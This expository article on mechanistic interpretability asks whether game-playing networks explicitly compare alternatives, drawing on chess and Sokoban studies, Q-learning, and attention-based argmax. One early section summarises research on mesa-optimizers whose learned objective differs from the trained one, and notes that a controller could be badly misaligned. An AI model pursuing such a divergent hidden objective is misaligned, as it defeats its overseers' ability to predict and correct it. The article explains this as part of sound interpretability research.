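# Internal value estimates of alternatives and the mechanisms that select among them

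## What it means for a network to compare alternatives

A neural network that plays a board game takes in a position and outputs a move. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces the procedure for choosing that move by adjusting the network's weights, often many millions of numbers, until the moves are good. Finding out what the procedure is requires looking inside the trained network, which is the work of a field called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can look for whether the network compares alternatives, meaning that it rates several moves and picks the one with the best rating, or chooses its move some other way.

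Suppose a position allows three moves, A, B and C, and the network plays A. It may have estimated how good each move is, say 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.3 for C, and chosen the move with the highest estimate. Or it may have learned to map positions directly to moves, so that certain features of the position activate a signal for A and nothing inside the network represents how good B would have been. The two mechanisms can produce the same move in every position.

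Designers of reinforcement learning systems, which learn from reward, have long built both kinds deliberately. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* contrasts action-value methods, which learn the values of actions and use them to select actions, with methods that learn a policy able to select actions "without consulting a value function". These are training methods, and a large network trained as a policy could still learn to score options in its intermediate layers, so the name of the method doesn't settle whether the network compares options.

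Watching the network play won't show which mechanism it uses either, if the two mechanisms always produce the same behavior. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this exactly for two very small systems, one whose units feed back into each other and one that is a one-way chain. At the delay at which they respond, both systems have the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit can distinguish them, and about 17 such trials bring the expected odds to 20 to 1.

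He and colleagues also studied 30 small networks that had learned to report whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. The smallest group of units that reliably carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This shows that networks can perform the same task equally well and still differ internally, although a difference in circuit size is milder than a difference in whether a network compares alternatives at all.

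### A working definition

Call an internal quantity that tracks how good one particular option is an *option score*, and an option that was available and not chosen a *rejected option*. A network makes an *explicit comparison* when all of the following hold:

1. It has a separate option score for at least two options, including a rejected one.
2. A learned component, the *selector*, has an output that depends on the order of those scores or on the difference between them.
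3. The network's choice depends causally on the selector.

In the example, A has a score of 2.0, B has 1.5 and C has 0.3. If we change only B's internal score, raising it to 2.5, a network that picks the largest score must switch to B. If we raise B's score only to 1.9, the network should stay with A, perhaps by a narrower margin.

Another network might have the same three scores but play A whenever A's score is above 1.8, and otherwise move on to B. This is a form of satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. This network also plays A at the start. If an experimenter raises B's score to 2.5, it still plays A, because it never compares B's score with A's. If the experimenter instead lowers A's score to 1.0, both networks switch to B. An experimenter who changes only the chosen move's score could therefore mistake one network for the other, whereas raising the rejected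 move's score distinguishes them.

The selector must be learned because nearly every network of this kind ends in a fixed formula, written by programmers, that turns its output numbers into a choice by favouring the largest. If that formula counted as a selector, the definition would not distinguish networks that weigh moves from networks that map positions straight to moves. The causal condition rules out networks that compute scores for several moves because the scores help predict who will win, but choose the move by some other path. A component in such a network could even rank the scores, but removing it would leave the move unchanged.

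### Optimizers, search and look-ahead

Much of the interest in the question comes from work on AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer in this sense depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well because a person optimized its design, but does no optimizing itself.

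"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion by which it picks its outputs a *mesa-objective*. The worry is that this criterion may differ from the one that training rewarded. For example, suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects. If such an agent scores its options, researchers could hope to tell from the scores which of the two it is after, before anyone moves it to the new maze.

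Explicit comparison and optimization in this sense can each occur without the other. If three unrelated rules of thumb supplied the scores for A, B and C, the network would compare them without having any single objective. A search that stopped at the first plan to pass a threshold could score plans on an objective without ever comparing two of them. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to give a system coherent goals, but that it remains unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

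Abram Demski also objects that the definition in Hubinger and colleagues covers selection but leaves out control. *Selection vs Control* (2019) describes these as two kinds of optimization. Selection can try out and evaluate many candidates before it outputs one, while control can follow only a single path and uses feedback to steer along it. A heat-seeking missile is his standard example of control. A plant is another, since it achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent target represented inside it. A powerful controller could also end up badly misaligned, so finding no comparison of alternatives in a network does not show that the network is safe.

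The two can be hard to tell apart. The LessWrong post *searching for searching for search* notes that one can redescribe a controller's rules, even a thermostat's, as a search over a very limited space. The three-part definition handles that case reasonably well. When a simple thermostat turns the heating on, it has no quantity for how good leaving the heating off would have been. Without a score for the rejected option, it makes no comparison, however one describes the rest.

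Search has other ingredients besides. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, list four:

- a representation of states, such as board positions;
- a transition model, which gives the states that an action can lead to;
- a heuristic, which decides what to explore next;
- a value function, which decides between plans when the exploring is over.

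A system compares alternatives mainly when it makes its final choice. A*, a classic path-finding algorithm, makes that choice by the actual length of the path. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, makes it by estimated values that it passes back up a tree of possible moves. Both comparisons happen in code that people wrote, and AlphaZero's code runs outside the network and calls it repeatedly. It remains an open question whether a network makes such comparisons internally when that outer program is switched off.

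Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, took this approach to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, and studied only its network. They report that the network represents good future moves and uses them to choose its current move, which they call *look-ahead*. They reserve *search* for the further step of comparing several lines of play, which they did not test for.

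Jenner described the gap more concretely in an interview with Filan (2024), in *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. The network might register that a certain checkmate would be good to have later and work back to the move that prepares it. Or it might go through the moves available now, find good follow-ups to each, and use these to evaluate the moves. His experiments do not distinguish between the two procedures, and only the second could contain an explicit comparison. A network could also do something in between, such as following one promising line and, if it turns out badly, falling back on a safe-looking move that it never scored.

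Filan suggested a thought experiment using a chess puzzle with two routes to checkmate, one by the knight and one by the rook, in which the network chooses the knight. The experimenter blocks the network's representation of the knight's later mate and checks whether the network now chooses the rook. A switch would show that the choice responds in a structured way to what the network predicts. It would not show that the network compares the two moves, because a network with a fallback move would also switch. Raising the rook's score while leaving the knight's unchanged would be a sharper test, if anyone can find the rook's score.

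Planning is related to comparing alternatives but distinct from it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which also studies Sokoban, defines planning by three conditions: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. An agent could meet all three without comparing alternatives, by drafting a single plan, finding its flaw and repairing it. A network could also compare alternatives only on how they look at present, without planning.

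### Inside a network

A network passes its input through a series of *layers*, each of which uses weights that stay fixed after training to turn one list of numbers into another. The numbers the layers produce for a particular input are the *activations*. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*.

A *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, keeps a separate list of activations for each position in its input. A position is a word or part of a word in a language model, and one of the 64 squares of the board in Leela's network. *Attention* moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For every pair of positions, each head computes a weight that sets how much information one takes from the other. A *recurrent* network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries a memory, called the hidden state, from each round to the next. The Sokoban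 network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied runs its three layers three times per move, so it performs nine sequential steps of computation before it acts.

The output parts of a network are also called heads, but they are unrelated to attention heads. A *policy head* assigns a probability to each action. A *value head* gives a single estimate of the expected result from the current state. Leela's network has both, on top of one shared transformer.

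A policy head first produces a raw number for each option, its *logit*. The *softmax* then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so that they add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$. If the logits for A, B and C were 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, the probabilities would be about 56%, 34% and 10%. With B at 2.5 they become 35%, 58% and 6%. Adding the same amount to all three logits changes nothing, since only the differences matter. When a single move has to come out, the program can draw one at random with these probabilities or take the *argmax*, which returns the option with the largest number. Softmax and argmax are the fixed formulas that do not count as learned selectors.

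### Reading and changing activations

To find an option score, researchers usually begin with a *probe*, a small model trained to read some quantity from the activations. The common linear probe multiplies each activation by a fitted coefficient and adds up the products. Given enough activations, a probe may learn to compute the quantity itself, so it needs a baseline. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with ones given only the raw board, and Jenner and colleagues compared theirs with probes on a copy of the network with random weights. Even a probe that beats its baseline shows only that the information is present in the activations. Jenner told Filan that with the probe alone he would be "pretty worried about any actual mechanistic claims", and Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes of the Sokoban network had relied partly on activations that merely correlated with the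 plan.

Causal claims require interventions. In *activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. If the output changes, it depends on something that differs between the two sets of activations. When the inputs are unrelated chess positions, almost everything differs, so patching reveals little about any one mechanism. Jenner and colleagues therefore made small changes to a position that strongly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, hoping to isolate what the stronger one does beyond simple pattern-matching.

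*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. It directly tests the causal condition, since a selector whose removal never changes the choice has no causal role in it. But a damaged network can also fail for reasons unrelated to the component's function. For example, the rest of the network may never have received zeros in training. For this reason, when Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to erase part of the Sokoban network's memory, they cleared its stored value and let the network recompute it from the current board. It also helps to check that ablating other components of similar size does less damage.

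*Steering* pushes activations or weights in a chosen direction to get a predicted change in behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied one set of weights by 1.4, which enabled a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 one. Raising B's score from 1.5 to 2.5 is also steering. But any network has some signal close to the output that means roughly "play B", and a strong enough push on it will produce B whether or not the network ever compared B with A. A switch to B is therefore evidence of comparison only if the experimenter has shown separately that the quantity they raised tracks how good B is, including in positions where the network plays something else, and that a learned component compares it with A's score.

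## Why value heads and Q-value outputs do not show comparison

Value heads and Q-value outputs do not show that a network compares its options. Many game-playing networks have a value head, which outputs one estimate of how well the game is going. That estimate is for the whole position, so it gives almost no information about the rejected moves. Some networks output a Q-value for every available action, including the rejected ones, but a programmer's code compares those values.

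### State value and action value

Reinforcement learning measures success by the *return*, the total reward from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. In chess the only reward is the result, for example +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A *policy*, written π, is a way of acting, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from following the policy straight away. It is therefore the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

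$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose a player has two moves, A and B, and always takes A. If A is worth 0.7, then V = 0.7 whether B is worth 0.1 or 0.69, even though the player must find A in the first case and the choice hardly matters in the second.

Even if the player sometimes takes B, V doesn't determine how A and B compare. For a player who picks each move half the time, V is 0.4 whether the values of A and B are (0.7, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4) or (0.1, 0.7), and the last pair reverses the ranking of the first. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so V gives one equation for about 30 unknown action values.

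For a perfect player, V equals the largest of the action values. A network could therefore compute V by scoring every move and taking the maximum, which would involve a comparison. But it could also estimate V from general features of the position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish did this. It added up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a fixed weight, without rating individual moves. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so Stockfish first searched through pending captures and checks. A value head that is accurate in sharp positions without such a search must use a more sophisticated method than Stockfish's sum, but that method could still be pattern recognition rather than a comparison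 of moves.

### How programmers train a value head

An *actor-critic* agent has a policy, the actor, and a value estimate, the critic, which helps train the policy. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced a well-known version called A3C. Its network typically has one softmax output for the policy and one linear output for the value estimate V, on top of shared layers. After the agent acts for a few steps, the training code estimates the return, R, by adding up the rewards and the estimated value of the state the agent has reached. It then moves V(s) towards R and changes the probability of the action taken in proportion to R − V(s).

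For example, suppose V(s) is 0.4. If the agent takes A and R is 0.7, the difference is +0.3 and training makes A more likely. If R is 0.1, the difference is −0.3 and training makes A less likely. The difference estimates the *advantage* of A, which is Q(s,A) − V(s). So the training code compares the result of the action taken with the average result expected from that state, and it doesn't need a separate value for B.

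After training, such an agent acts from its policy output alone. Deleting the weights of the value output would not change any action, so the value output does not meet the causal condition in the definition of explicit comparison. This argument does not cover the shared layers, because the policy may use features there that the network learned in order to predict V.

AlphaZero trains its value head differently. The policy head outputs a list of move probabilities **p** and the value head a single value v. The search outside the network, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both to explore possible continuations, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes. At each step of a simulated game, the search favours moves that it has visited rarely, that the policy head rates as likely, and that have led to high values on average. Its final move probabilities, **π**, depend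 on how often it visited each move. The training loss is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is the game's eventual result, θ stands for the network's weights and c is a constant. The first term pulls v towards the result, the middle term pulls the policy head towards the search's probabilities, and the last discourages large weights.

Suppose the search runs 400 simulations, of which 300 start with A, 80 with B and 20 with C. If it sets its probabilities in proportion to the visits, the policy head's targets are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The rejected moves also get targets, but these record how often the search tried each move, not directly how good it is. The value head's target is the result of the game, regardless of how good B and C were. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used the same loss with results of only +1 or −1, according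 to *Learning to Play* (2026), so each game gave the value head one bit to learn from.

The results also come from games in which the search chose the moves, so the value head learns how well the network and search play together. For AlphaZero, the policy in the formula for V is therefore the search's probabilities, not the policy head's. Without the search, the value head still estimates results for play with search, while the policy head gives the move probabilities of a much weaker player. This is one reason to expect positions where Leela's value output and its move disagree.

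### Q-learning networks

Networks trained by *Q-learning* have a better claim to compare their options, because they estimate Q(s,a) for every action, including those they will not take. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, give the usual training loss for one step of play:

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, γ sets how much future rewards count, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights that changes slowly. Suppose the step brings no reward, γ is 1, and the actions in the next state have values 0.8 and 0.3. The target is then 0.8. If the network currently estimates 0.7 for the action it took, training raises that estimate.

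The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it acts at random. The random actions give it experience of options it would otherwise reject, so their Q-values can become accurate too. Raising only B's Q-value above A's makes the agent switch from A to B, as a system that compares its options should.

The agent as a whole compares A with B, but it does so using an argmax in the programmer's code, which does not count as a learned selector. The argmax would pick the largest output even if the network's outputs were not values. So a Q-learning network meets the requirement for separate option scores, but its outputs do not show a learned selector.

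There is reason to expect that a Q-network has no internal selector comparing the actions available in s. The correct value of Q(s,A) depends on what happens after action A, and usually not on how good another action B would have been. A layer that lowered A's output because B looked better would make the estimate worse. The correct value does depend on the best action available after A, so an accurate Q-learning network might compare those later actions internally, or it might recognise promising positions without comparing anything. The max in the training formula is in the programmer's code and shows only what the network had to approximate.

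### Three chess predictors from ChessBench

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built chess players in which it is unusually clear where the comparison happens. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the winning chances in each position and after each legal move. The dataset, ChessBench, has about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion action values. They trained transformers to predict three things.

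The *action-value* predictor takes a position and a move and predicts the chance of winning after that move. The program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times on average, and picks the move with the highest prediction. The *state-value* predictor takes only a position. The program makes each legal move on a copy of the board, runs the network on each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. The *behavioural-cloning* predictor learns only which move Stockfish rated best. It takes a position and outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves in a single forward pass, and the program picks the most likely legal one.

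The action-value predictor scores moves A and B in separate forward passes, and neither pass has access to the other's activations or result. The network therefore can't compare the two scores. The program stores them and compares them afterwards. The same is true of the state-value predictor. Within one pass, either network might still compare the opponent's possible replies, since the value of a move depends on the best reply to it.

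Ruoss and colleagues also changed how these players choose without changing the networks. The action-value player could not detect that a move would draw by repeating a position, so they added code that set the winning chances of such a move to 50%. In won positions, it sometimes wandered between routes to checkmate because many moves had winning chances near 100%. They therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed. Code outside the network also supplied the list of legal moves. Without that list, the action-value network picked a legal move in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions, because its training included no illegal moves and its scores for them were meaningless. The behavioural-cloning network, also without the list, picked a legal move 99.5% of the time.

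The largest action-value model, with 270 million parameters, reached 2895 Elo against humans in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues compared all three predictors using smaller models with 9 million parameters. The table gives Elo ratings relative to behavioural cloning.

| Predictor | Forward passes per move | Selection by the program | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of training examples |
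|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | About 30 | Highest value for the player | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | About 30 | Lowest value for the opponent | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | Most probable move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

A set of games yields about 30 times as many action values as positions, which explains the action-value predictor's lead in the "same games" column. With equal numbers of examples, the action-value and state-value predictors are about equally strong. Behavioural cloning stays roughly 250 points behind both, which corresponds to scoring about 19% against either.

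Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the behavioural-cloning network does worse because of its training labels, since the best move alone carries less information than a value. They expect that training on a full distribution over moves would remove most of the difference, though they did not test this. The network's weaker results may therefore not be due to its not comparing moves.

The behavioural-cloning player often chooses the right move, but its probabilities are rather poor scores for the moves it rejects. On test positions, it found Stockfish's best move 56.7% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the state-value player, which had nearly the same number of training examples. Ruoss and colleagues also measured how well each player's ordering of all the legal moves matched Stockfish's, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The state-value player scored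 0.215 and the behavioural-cloning player only 0.116. The cloned network's intermediate layers might still contain better scores.

A network with both a policy head and a value head allows a closer comparison, because it can choose moves with either head using the same weights. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) tested both methods in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, using their largest network, which has about 240 million parameters and a design developed for Leela. Playing the policy head's top-ranked move takes one forward pass and reached 2347 Elo. Choosing by the value head takes one pass per legal move, which they describe as "emulating a search of depth 1", and reached 2385. Ruoss and colleagues found larger gaps for two other networks. An older Leela network reached 2292 with its policy head and 2418 with its value head, and AlphaZero reached 1777 and 1992. The older Leela network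 took 4.3 milliseconds per move with its policy head and 117 with its value head.

When a program steps through the moves with the value head, the comparison is explicit, but the program makes it rather than the network. Monroe and Chalmers' policy head comes within 38 points of this method in a single pass. We would expect this result if the network had learned to compare moves internally, but also if it had learned very good patterns for picking them. Only single-pass players could have learned to compare the moves now available, because only they process all of those moves together in one pass.

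### The softmax links independent options

Researchers who look for comparison inside a single-pass player often reduce the signal for one move and watch what happens to another. The softmax at the output can mislead them. Suppose A and B both have a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 0.50. If an experimenter lowers only B's logit to 0, A's probability becomes

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88$$

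If options A and B both have a logit of 2 and B's falls to 0, A's softmax probability rises from 50% to 88%, although its own logit hasn't changed. The rise comes entirely from dividing by a smaller sum, so it doesn't show that B had been suppressing A. Log-odds have the same problem. With two options, the log-odds of A are its logit minus B's, so they rise from 0 to 2 in this example.

The action-value player shows that this happens even when two options are certainly evaluated independently. For the first five moves of its online games, Ruoss and colleagues drew moves at random from a softmax over the predicted values multiplied by 200. If the values are fractions between 0 and 1, lowering B from 0.52 to 0.51 while A stays at 0.52 raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, even though the network computed A's value in a separate forward pass. The player also has a softmax inside each pass,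 but it covers 128 ranges of winning chances for a single move, so it doesn't link moves to each other.

Researchers need to look at the raw logits to find competition inside the network. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input. Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured the change in a single move's logit because, unlike a probability, a logit has a meaning that doesn't depend on the other moves.

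Litman found that in positions where Maia-3 could fork the opponent's king and queen, raising the rating input from 700 to 2500 cut the probability of the best alternative move from about 0.14 to between 0.06 and 0.09. The network may have scored the alternative lower at the higher rating, or it may only have scored the fork higher and left the alternative's score unchanged.

Raw logits have a different weakness, which is that training hardly controls their overall level, because only their differences affect the probabilities. If lowering B's internal signal raises A's logit by 0.5, it may have raised every other logit by 0.5 as well. A third option, C, is a useful control because the ratio of A's probability to C's depends only on their two logits. With logits of 2, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, A is 2.7 times as likely as C, and lowering B's logit to 0 doesn't change this. If the ratio does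 change when the experimenter lowers B's internal signal, something before the softmax has linked the options. An equal rise in A's and C's logits is harder to interpret, because B may have been suppressing both or the overall level may have moved.

All of this concerns the output softmax, which has no learned computation after it. Attention also uses a softmax, but later layers can use the result, so it could form part of a learned selector.

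### What would turn a value output into evidence

A value head would become evidence of comparison if researchers showed that separate scores for several moves feed into it and that the network uses the same scores to choose. Suppose the internal scores are 0.7 for move A and 0.1 for move B, the value head outputs 0.7, and the network plays A. If the network takes the maximum, raising B's score to 0.6 should change neither the output nor the move, but raising it to 0.8 should raise the output to 0.8 and make the network play B.

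If the output rose to 0.8 but the network still played A, the network would be comparing moves to evaluate the position but choosing its move in some other way. If the output rose a little even with B at 0.6, the value head would probably be averaging the scores, which uses both without determining which is larger. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for instance, the output would rise from 0.64 to 0.69.

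A Q-learning network lacks a learned selector. If engineers added a trained layer that took the network's action values as input and chose the action, that layer might compare them. Researchers could check whether its output depended on the differences between the values or, for example, only on whether the first value passed a threshold.

Researchers would also have to find the option scores in a policy network. ChessBench could help because it provides Stockfish values for every legal move, including the rejected ones. A probe could be trained to predict these values from the intermediate layers of the behavioural-cloning network. If it succeeded, and did better than a probe given only the board, researchers could raise B's score and check whether A's raw logit falls.

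Even such a fall could have a simpler cause. Training a softmax output on the right move pushes each logit in proportion to

$$y_j - p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the current probability of move j and $y_j$ is 1 for the right move and 0 for the others. If B is right and A has a probability of 0.3, training raises B's logit and lowers A's, even if A is almost as good. A feature such as an undefended enemy queen can therefore come to raise the logit for capturing the queen and lower the logits for other moves directly. Strengthening that feature would make B look better and A's logit fall, without the network comparing two scores.

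Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing positions where B is good for different reasons, such as winning a rook in one and forcing checkmate in another. A component that compares scores should respond to B's score in all of these positions, while a link from one feature should work only where that feature is present. Raising A's and B's scores by the same amount should not change the output of a component that computes their difference. If researchers remove that component, they should still be able to read both scores with the probe, but the network should get worse at choosing between A and B.

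## How a transformer can pick the largest of several scores

In a transformer, attention heads and feed-forward layers could both compare the scores of moves A and B. An attention head can compare scores stored at different positions. A feed-forward layer comes after the attention heads in each transformer layer and works on one position at a time, so it can compare only scores that are already at the same position.

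### Selection by one attention head

Suppose a transformer has stored moves A, B and C at three positions, each with its option score, and has to assemble its choice at a fourth. An attention head multiplies the activations at the fourth position by a learned matrix to get a *query*, q. It multiplies the activations at each move's position by two other learned matrices to get a *key*, k, and a *value vector*, v. Despite the name, a value vector need not have anything to do with how good a move is. The head then computes

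$$s_j = q \cdot k_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad y = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Each position's attention score, s, is the dot product of the query and that position's key. The softmax turns these scores into weights, w, and the output, y, is the average of the value vectors, weighted by w.

Such a head can pick the best move if the keys contain the option scores and the query reads them out. Each attention score is then the option score times a constant that depends on the size of the learned weights. If the constant is 1, the option scores 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3 give A, B and C weights of 56%, 34% and 10%, and the output is a blend of all three moves. If the constant is 10, the attention scores are 20, 15 and 3, and A gets 99.3% of the weight.

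The head's output depends on the value vectors. If they contain the option scores, the head acts as a maximum and returns roughly the largest score, 1.997 in the sharper case. If they contain the identities of the moves, it acts as an argmax and returns "A". Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the proper name for the softmax would be "softargmax", since its weights indicate where the largest number is.

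If A and B swapped scores, the maximum would stay at 2.0 but the argmax would change from A to B. So an attention head that returns only the largest score could provide enough information for a value head, but not for a policy head, which has to identify the move to play. Value vectors can also contain both an alternative's score and its identity.

The softmax is a fixed formula, but learned matrices determine its inputs, so the attention head as a whole can be a learned selector.

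### How large a lead the winner needs

Suppose the winner's attention score is γ higher than those of n − 1 rivals, which are all tied. The winner's weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^{\gamma}}{e^{\gamma} + n - 1}$$

For this to be at least 1 − d, the lead must satisfy

$$\gamma \ge \ln\frac{(1-d)(n-1)}{d}$$

For the highest-scoring option to get 99% of the weight, its score must lead the others by about 5.7 with 4 options, 8.0 with the 30 legal moves of a typical chess position, 8.7 with 64 options and 11.5 with 1,000. These figures assume that the other options are tied, which is the hardest case for a given lead over the runner-up, because an option with a lower score gets less of the weight.

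The n in the formula is the number of positions the head can attend to, which may be much larger than the number of options. In a 1,000-word text with four possible answers, the other 996 words also receive some weight unless their attention scores are far lower.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, give a related bound on the total error. They compare the head's weights with perfect ones, which would be 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else. If the winner leads every other position by at least γ, the differences add up to at most

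$$2n\,e^{-\gamma}$$

With 4 options and a lead of 5.7, the bound is 0.027. If the rivals are tied, the true total is 0.02, because the winner is missing 0.01 and the rivals share that 0.01. The bound is therefore fairly tight.

*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis et al., 2026) derives the lead formula for a model of memory closely related to attention. In this model, the lead consists of how much better the winner matches the query and a bias that the context adds to some of the stored items. A selecting head in a chess network could have a similar bias, for example towards captures. Raising B's option score slightly above A's would then not always make the network switch to B, even though the head compares the two.

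Near-ties are a problem for any selector of this kind. If the option scores of A and B are 0.52 and 0.51 and the constant is 10, A leads by only 0.1 after multiplication and gets 52.5% of the weight. The output is then an almost even mixture of the two moves, and an exact tie would make it exactly even.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, show how to avoid this in a hand-built transformer. They add a small position-dependent term to the attention scores, then scale up all the scores until that term breaks ties without overturning any real lead. They also show that ordinary attention can closely imitate attention that looks only at the top-scoring positions if the scores are divided by a *temperature* somewhat smaller than the smallest lead that occurs. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 is the same as multiplying by 10.

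### Why attention spreads out as items are added

The lead that a winner needs grows with the number of items, but the attention scores of a trained network have a limited range. Veličković and colleagues prove that attention must therefore spread out. If the highest and lowest attention scores differ by at most S, and the temperature is T, every weight lies between two limits:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-S/T} \;\le\; w_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{S/T}$$

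With S and T fixed, both limits shrink towards zero as n grows, so even the best item eventually gets little weight.

Their theorem extends this to whole transformers. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a temperature above zero, layers that are all continuous functions, and a head that attends to the entire input. A finite vocabulary keeps the first activations within a bounded region. Continuous layers map that region to another bounded one, and attention only averages vectors, so its outputs stay bounded too. Queries and keys are therefore bounded at every depth, and so are their products, however long the input is.

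Veličković and colleagues also measured the range of attention scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The range averaged 5.7 across the model's heads. That is just enough to give one of four positions 99% of the weight, but it can give one of 4,000 positions at most 7%. The widest range was 14.8, which is enough to give one of 4,000 positions over 99%. So a typical head in this model couldn't have put most of its weight on one token in that file, although a few heads could have.

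To see the effect in a simple case, they trained a network with a single attention head to output the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The task requires an argmax, since the highest priority itself gives no information about the class. The training sets had 5 to 16 items. The table shows the accuracy on larger sets, averaged over ten training runs, with and without a remedy called *adaptive temperature*.

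| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

With 16,384 items the network does little better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. Dispersion probably isn't the only cause, because larger sets also require more precise scores. Among n random numbers between 0 and 1, the largest exceeds the second largest by 1/(n + 1) on average, which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.001 for 1,024. In the larger sets, the wrong item sometimes had the highest attention score.

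This is why one can't set the temperature of a trained network to zero, which would put all the weight on the top-scoring item even when it is the wrong one. Adaptive temperature instead measures how spread out the attention weights are and lowers the temperature according to a fitted formula, without changing any learned parameters. The gains in the table are small. When Veličković and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with adaptive temperature on thirty algorithmic tasks, the model did better than the ordinary version on nearly all of them. They call the method ad hoc and say that the theorem still applies to it.

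Other researchers have since tried to scale the scores with the length of the input. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with a version that multiplies the attention scores by s log n, where s is a number the network can learn. A lead of g then becomes g·s·log n, and n − 1 tied rivals together have about

$$n^{\,1-gs}$$

times the winner's weight. If g is larger than 1/s, this shrinks as the input grows, so attention becomes sharper. Models trained this way could still retrieve key information fairly accurately from texts up to ten times as long as those in training. The method breaks the theorem's assumption of a fixed temperature, but it helps only if the winner's lead stays large enough as rivals are added.

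*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) repeated the maximum-finding task at several fixed temperatures. At the usual temperature, accuracy fell from 99.2% on the smallest sets to 24.1% on the largest, while at a temperature of 0.0004 it fell only to 43.4%. The paper recommends replacing softmax with entmax, which can give poor items a weight of exactly zero. But if entmax is too sharp, it puts all the weight on one item, which leaves no training signal for improving the scores. The paper therefore scales entmax with the input length.

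*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studies language models that search very large collections of documents, and it also traces failures to the spreading of attention. Besides scaling the scores, it tests a step that first selects some of the documents and lets only their tokens into the softmax, which reduces n instead of increasing the lead.

This isn't much of an obstacle for a chess network. A board always has 64 squares, so if the network learns to produce leads of 8.7 in training, those leads will still be large enough in use. Dispersion matters more for language models, whose inputs can be far longer than those they were trained on.

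### Selection in feed-forward layers

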